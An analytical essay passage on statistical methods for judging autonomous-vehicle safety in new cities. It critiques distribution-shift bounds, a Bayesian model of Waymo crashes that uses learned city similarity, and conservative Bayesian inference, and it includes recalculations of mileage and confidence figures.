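If the cost is instead a city's failure rate, the 41% is a share of the highest rate any city could have. An operator who could rule out rates above 10 per 100,000 would get a useful result, because the average over all cities could then be at most about 4 per 100,000 higher than the average over the 15. But the operator would first have to show that no city's rate exceeds 10 per 100,000, which is most of what a similarity claim has to show.

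Majumdar and colleagues also extend the guarantee to new environments from a different distribution, provided the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most a known $B$. In their example, the new obstacles tended to be wider and $B$ was 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, while the true rate was about 8%. The guarantee again depends on a distance, this time between two populations of environments, and that distance is still poorly suited to rare failures. With the same $B$, an average of 1 failure per 100,000 in the old population is compatible with about 1,300 per 100,000 in the new one. Fifteen cities are also too few to estimate $B$ between past and future launches.

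### A model of Waymo's crashes

Most of these guarantees use only one fact about a city, that it belongs to the population, even if the operator knows more. An insurer would want to use more, such as that Denver's streets resemble Austin's more than San Francisco's. Doyeon Jang attempts this in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) by combining crash records with a learned measure of similarity between cities.

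The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, all with the driving system engaged. They happened in four metropolitan areas: San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang estimates that the fleet drove about 116 million miles there in that time. The model treats the number of crashes as random, with an average equal to the miles driven times a rate $r$, where

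$$\log r=\beta_0+x\cdot\beta+\alpha_{\text{city}}+\gamma_{\text{version}}+\delta_{\text{city, version}}$$

Here $x$ contains six measurements of the area, including rain, fog, junction density and the share of night driving. $\alpha$ covers whatever else makes a city better or worse, $\gamma$ covers what makes a software version better or worse, and $\delta$ allows a version to work better in some cities than in others.

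Actuaries have long handled sparse records by taking a weighted average of a group's own rate and the overall rate. They call the weight on the group's own rate its *credibility*. In Jang's figures, Phoenix has 2.90 crashes per million miles, the four cities together have 5.59, and Phoenix's credibility is 0.455. The estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or about 4.4 crashes per million miles. A new city has no record, so its credibility is zero and its estimate is the overall rate.

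The learned similarity is meant to improve on that. Jang divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each by its roads, land use, population and history of crashes involving human drivers. A small neural network turns each description into 32 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to hexagons with nearly equal human crash rates, so "similar" here means similar for human drivers. Averaging these numbers over a city's hexagons gives one point for the city, and the similarity $s$ of two cities falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between their points increases.

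These similarities then determine how far the city effects $\alpha$ move together, through what statisticians call a Gaussian-process prior. With one old city, whose effect is $\alpha_A$, the effect in the new city has

$$\text{mean } s\,\alpha_A\qquad\text{and variance } \sigma^2(1-s^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a city effect. If $s$ is 1, the new city inherits the old one's effect exactly. If $s$ is 0, the old city gives no information about it. Several old cities work in the same way, with an allowance for their similarity to each other.

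The scale of $s$ is partly a convention. Jang sets it so that the median pair among the seven cities has a similarity of 0.5. The similarity of 0.91 between Phoenix and Austin therefore means they are much closer than most pairs in this group, and adding other cities could change the number.

Jang tested the model by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual number of crashes, so a score closer to zero is better. In the table, "exchangeable" means the model allows cities to differ but treats no pair as more alike than any other.

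| City left out | One rate for all cities | Exchangeable cities | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −16.99 | −6.63 | −6.95 |
| Phoenix | −86.94 | −5.78 | −5.95 |
| Los Angeles | −13.36 | −7.62 | −7.43 |
| Austin | −15.87 | −8.16 | −9.84 |
| Total | −133.16 | −28.19 | −30.17 |

The model that learned similarity between areas did slightly worse than the one that ignored it. Models using two cruder measures of similarity, one based on raw area measurements and one on human crash rates alone, scored −30.23 and −29.57. Jang reports that the order of these models changes between fitting runs, so the test doesn't show which is best. It is strong evidence, though, against assuming that all areas have the same crash rate.

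To estimate how much data a test would need, Jang simulated cities whose crash rates did follow the learned similarity. Even then, about a quarter of the simulated tests with four cities and 648 crashes showed no advantage for it. With 40 crashes per city, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the measure based on raw area measurements.

Waymo now serves more than twelve cities, but few have had the 40 crashes needed. At about 5 crashes per million miles, 40 crashes take 8 million miles, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven that far only in the five areas in its own analysis. This count includes every reported crash, whoever was at fault. For insurance claims in which Waymo was liable, Jang cites a rate of about 0.43 per million miles. At that rate, 40 claims would take 93 million miles in each city, about as many as Waymo had ever driven in Phoenix.

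Jang also predicts crash rates for three cities before any local driving. The median predictions are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.18 for Boston and 0.98 for Denver, all far below the lowest rate in the four old cities. They appear to be low because the formula for a new city leaves out the software version. The version that accounts for about 99% of the crash records has an estimated effect of 1.81 on the log scale, which multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the medians to roughly 4, 7 and 6.

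The 95% ranges are very wide. Miami's runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a factor of 250. Data from local driving soon outweighs the forecast. Three crashes in the first million miles would raise Miami's median from 0.68 to 2.13, and zero crashes would lower it to 0.30.

### Austin's miles

Phoenix and Austin have the highest similarity of any pair among the four cities, but Jang's crash rates for them are 2.90 and 10.15 per million miles. That would be strong evidence against the measure if the rates were right. The crash reports contain no mileage, so Jang divided the 116 million miles among the cities according to their shares of Waymo's total miles up to December 2025. Phoenix has had the service much longer than Austin, so this method gives Phoenix too many recent miles and Austin too few.

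Waymo's total for Austin rose from 3.22 million miles at the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz, to 10.72 million at the end of December, according to Waymo. That six-month increase of 7.5 million miles is already more than the 7.29 million that Jang assigns to Austin for the whole period. By June 2026 the total was 21.06 million, according to Waymo's safety page. The right-hand columns below use the growth from July to December 2025 plus two-thirds of the growth in the following half-year, to cover January to April.

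| City | Crashes | Miles in Jang's study (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Miles from Waymo's totals (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 42.9 | 5.9 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 37.9 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 40.9 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 | 136.1 | 4.8 |

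In the recalculation, Austin's rate falls by half and San Francisco's becomes the highest. The new rates are approximate, because the fleet was growing during 2026 and the crash data may include part of June 2025. But the ratio of Austin's rate to Phoenix's depends only on how the miles are divided between the two cities, and it drops from 3.5 to about 1.5. Allowing for chance in the crash counts, the 95% range for that ratio is roughly 1.1 to 1.9.

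This weakens the case against learned similarity, which scored 1.98 points worse than treating the cities as exchangeable. Austin accounts for 1.68 of those points. The similarity measure rated Austin as similar to Phoenix, which had the lowest crash rate, while the mileage error gave Austin the highest. The case against a single rate for all cities is also weaker, because repeating that calculation with the new mileage gives a score of about −39, compared with the −133 Jang found.

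The corrected rates still provide no evidence for the measure. Jang's text gives similarities for four pairs of these cities, and the most similar pair still has the largest difference in crash rates.

| Pair | Similarity | Higher rate divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix and Austin | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| Los Angeles and Austin | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Los Angeles and San Francisco | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Los Angeles and Phoenix | 0.53 | 1.29 |

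The model applies similarity only to the part of each city's rate that the six area measurements don't explain, so two similar cities can have different rates if one has more rain. But four cities are too few to estimate six such effects precisely. Before seeing the data, Jang gave each effect a standard deviation of 0.5, and the data reduced it only to between 0.34 and 0.47.

The four cities' crash rates give a rough forecast for a fifth city without any measure of similarity. If the logarithms of city rates follow a bell curve and the cities are a random sample, the 95% range for the fifth city is 2.2 to 10 crashes per million miles with the corrected mileage, and 0.9 to 42 with Jang's mileage. Correcting the mileage narrows the forecast more than any similarity measure has so far.

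### "No worse than" as a probability

An operator with only one old city cannot estimate how much cities vary. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start from a judgement about the two areas. In their 2026 paper, $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the unknown chances of failure per scenario in the old and new areas. The assessor states a probability that the new area is no worse:

$$\Pr(X_B\le X_A)=\varphi$$

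The assessor also states a confidence $\theta$ that each failure rate is below some small value $\epsilon$. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a complete prior, with a probability for every combination of the two rates, which few assessors could defend. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead uses the lowest confidence given by any prior that agrees with the stated judgements.

Suppose the system has completed $n_A$ scenarios in the old area and $n_B$ in the new one without a failure. The confidence that the new failure rate is at most $p_r$ is then

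$$C=\inf_F\frac{\int_{x_B\le p_r}(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF(x_A,x_B)}{\int(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF(x_A,x_B)}$$

where $F$ ranges over all priors with $\Pr(X_A\le\epsilon)=\Pr(X_B\le\epsilon)=\theta$ and $\Pr(X_B\le X_A)=\varphi$. The product in the integrals is the chance of a spotless record in both areas if the failure rates are $x_A$ and $x_B$.

The worked example is the first section's comparison of winter and summer driving, with winter as the old area. The assessor is 80% confident that each failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that summer is no worse, and wants to show that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the published confidence is 84.4% without any winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones, and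 that the benefit levels off as the old record grows. This happens because more winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

The method takes the lowest confidence over all permitted priors, so a published figure is too high if even one permitted prior gives a lower value. The following prior meets all three conditions.

| Prior probability | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | Probability after 1,000 safe scenarios in A and 200 in B |
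|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 84.7% |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 11.2% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in A | 4.1% |

Only the first two rows have an acceptable failure rate in B, so the confidence is 84.7%, about five points below the published value. A similar prior gives 82.7% instead of the published 84.4%. The published figures may come from an approximate search over priors, or from a further condition that the paper does not state. The exchange rate is still of the right order, since 1,000 old scenarios replace about 160 new ones when the exact minimum is used.

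Under these conditions, more safe scenarios in A can eventually reduce confidence. After 10,000 safe scenarios in A and none in B, the prior in the table gives a confidence of 72%, down from the assessor's initial 80%. The longer A's record stays perfect, the better it fits the third row, in which A never fails and B is unsafe. An assessor could exclude that combination, but would need a reason to think it impossible.

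Even in the favourable range, the record from A only slightly reduces the testing needed in B. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 failure-free scenarios in B without any record from A, and about 1,570 with 1,000 scenarios from A. The 80% prior confidence in B reduces the number more than the driving in A does, since the rule of three, which uses no prior, gives 3,000 scenarios. For a new city, that 80% must itself be justified, presumably in part by B's resemblance to A. The target of 1 in 1,000 is also very weak. For 1 in 100,000, with $\epsilon$ reduced in proportion, all these scenario counts would be 100 times larger.

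The approach is still more transparent than counting the old record in full or discarding it, because it expresses the similarity claim as a number, $\varphi$, that a reviewer can dispute.

### From exposure to φ

The 90% in this example is based on the drop in adverse scenarios described in the first section, from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. The paper gives no formula for calculating $\varphi$ from this drop.

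A higher failure rate within adverse scenarios can outweigh the drop. Suppose the system fails in 1 of every 1,000 adverse scenarios in A and in 1 of every 100,000 other scenarios in both areas. If the adverse failure rate doubles in B, the overall rates are

$$\text{A: }\;0.14\times0.001+0.86\times0.00001=0.000149$$

$$\text{B: }\;0.09\times0.002+0.91\times0.00001=0.000189$$

B is then 27% worse than A, although it has a third fewer adverse scenarios. The two areas perform equally well when the adverse failure rate rises by a factor of 1.55, so with these figures $\varphi$ is the probability that the factor is below 1.55. Weather statistics contain no information about it.

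One way to estimate $\varphi$ is from the variation between old cities. If failure rates in adverse scenarios vary between cities as much as Waymo's overall crash rates do, the probability that one city's rate is less than 1.55 times another's is about 0.87 with the corrected mileage for the four cities and about 0.70 with Jang's mileage, allowing for how few cities there are. Both values are below the example's 0.9. With either one, and the example's other settings unchanged, the exact minimum before any driving in B is below 80% however many safe scenarios A supplies, so the old record adds nothing.
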